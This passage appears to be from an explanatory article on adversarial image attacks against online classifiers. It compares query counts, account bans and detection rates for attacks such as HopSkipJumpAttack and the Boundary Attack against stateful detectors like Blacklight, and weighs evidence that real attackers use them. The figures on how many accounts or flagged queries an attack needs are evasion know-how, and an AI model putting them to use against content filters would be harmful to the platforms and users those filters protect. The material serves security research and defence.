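| CGBA | 9.7–10.0 | 5.6–6.2 |

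For HopSkipJumpAttack, the typical change per color value fell from about 15 levels to about 8. When a flagged query counted only twice as much as an unflagged one, most gains were small. The modified attacks also did better than Debenedetti's version of HopSkipJumpAttack when only flagged queries counted.

These are the best available figures for an attacker who is penalized for getting caught, but the penalties are assumed, since no platform banned anyone in the experiments. A constant penalty per flagged query also leaves out what a platform might do after the same person opens a third or fourth new account.

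### Watching for runs of similar queries

These attacks are also conspicuous because the attacker sends hundreds or thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. A filter that only counts violations does not measure this similarity.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector stores each user's recent queries as short codes from a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar codes. For each new query, it calculates the average distance from the query's code to the 50 nearest stored codes and raises an alarm if that average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm. After an alarm, the service cancels the account and clears the stored queries.

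In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples near the current image, took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks succeeded every time, so the defense makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Both results amount to one alarm per 51 queries. This detector can't raise alarms any faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Each account therefore lasts about 51 queries, so in 2019 an attacker needed hundreds of accounts to make one adversarial image. An attack that needs 273 queries, the median for ADBA on ResNet-50, would take about five accounts, and one that needs 20 would finish before the detector could raise an alarm.

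Blacklight, by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), reacts sooner and compares queries from all users. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into overlapping strips, and computes a hash of each strip, a short code that reveals nothing about its contents. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match those of a single earlier image. A small perturbation leaves most of the rounded strips unchanged, so most of the hashes still match.

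The table shows how Blacklight did against targeted label-only attacks. Coverage is the share of an attack's queries that it detected.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, coverage | CIFAR-10, queries before detection | ImageNet, coverage | ImageNet, queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, label-only | 98.4% | 2 | 95.2% | 6 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 28 | 94.9% | 48 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 96.4% | 6 | 98.3% | 7 |

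Blacklight detected every attack, and when it rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The Boundary Attack took longest to detect because its early images are still far apart.

Li and colleagues report that the earlier detector flagged less than 2% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and that 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against it. The detector can flag at most one query in 51 because it clears its memory after each alarm. It relies on canceling accounts to stop the attacker, so the comparison mainly shows that canceling accounts fails against an attacker who has many of them.

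False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice than in these tests. Blacklight's false-positive rate was below 0.1% on standard test images, which include few near-duplicates. Users, by contrast, upload bursts of almost identical photographs and repost the same memes, and consecutive frames from a fixed camera can be nearly the same. Even at 0.1%, a platform with a million legitimate uploads a day would reject 1,000 of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on how many attacks such a defense can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Adaptive attackers, who know that a service looks for similar queries, have weakened these defenses.

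### One query is hard to notice

A transfer attack may send only one query, the finished image, so there is no run of similar queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their detector can't catch such attacks, and they suggest combining it with adversarial training on examples from other models.

Debenedetti's team describes transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy but limited in how often they succeed. Strictly speaking, each failure is a flagged query, because the filter recognizes the submitted image. If a share $s$ of the images get through, the attacker collects an average of $(1-s)/s$ flags per success. At the average success rates against Mamede's deepfake detectors, 7.2% and 19.5%, that is about 13 and 4 flags. The best decision-based attack on the commercial NSFW detector needed 79 flagged queries.

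This comparison is rough because the systems and budgets differ. It also assumes that the attacker needs only one of several images to get through. That is probably true of a spammer with a thousand pictures, but someone who needs one specific picture to pass may still have to search with queries. For the spammer, even a mediocre transfer attack is probably more practical than a decision-based one.

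### What attackers in the field do

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against systems based on machine learning, and that security practitioners have therefore given adversarial defenses low priority. The idea for the paper came from a 2022 seminar, where attendees from industry said that real attackers guess. The seminar opened with Kathrin Grosse's survey of practitioners, which took its title, "Why do so?", from a common reaction to the question of securing machine learning.

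The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to compare web pages with the sites of known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team found evasion tricks known for decades in a small sample of the rest.

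Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, cite over 9,000 "evasions" in a month, apparently for the same pages. The word "evasions" overstates the evidence for deliberate attacks, because a page can confuse a detector by accident. In their own study, they showed 126 people phishing pages that such a detector had been uncertain about, without telling them that the subject was phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including computing experts, while others were easy to spot. A phisher needs a page that gets past the filter and then convinces a person, but the page can be crude and the change to it doesn't have to be small in the L2 norm.

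The number of queries can also be a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who values time more than queries would prefer the third-placed team's approach.

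The Boundary Attack computes no gradients, so the slogan about gradients doesn't rule out decision-based attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient step in its attack with random trials, keeping whichever change works best. There is stronger evidence that attackers don't use decision-based attacks in practice, because nobody found an adversarial example of any kind in the incident database.

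Debenedetti's team cites a report of something similar, a 2019 study by Kan Yuan and colleagues of real adversarial images in illicit online promotion. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and notes that researchers carried out some of the "real-world" attacks without malice. Such cases prove that an attack can work on a production system, but not that criminals would go to the trouble of using it.

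An empty record is also weak evidence that nothing happened. An incident enters a database only if someone notices it, recognizes the cause and makes it public. If attackers had used adversarial images 1,000 times, and each use had a one in 1,000 chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no reports would still be $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence about some attacks than about others. A decision-based attack leaves hundreds of similar images in the target's logs, many of them flagged, so a company that looked would probably find it, though it might not tell anyone. A successful transfer attack would be harder to find because it leaves only one image, which the filter accepted. On their closing slide, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer that they can't prove it yet.
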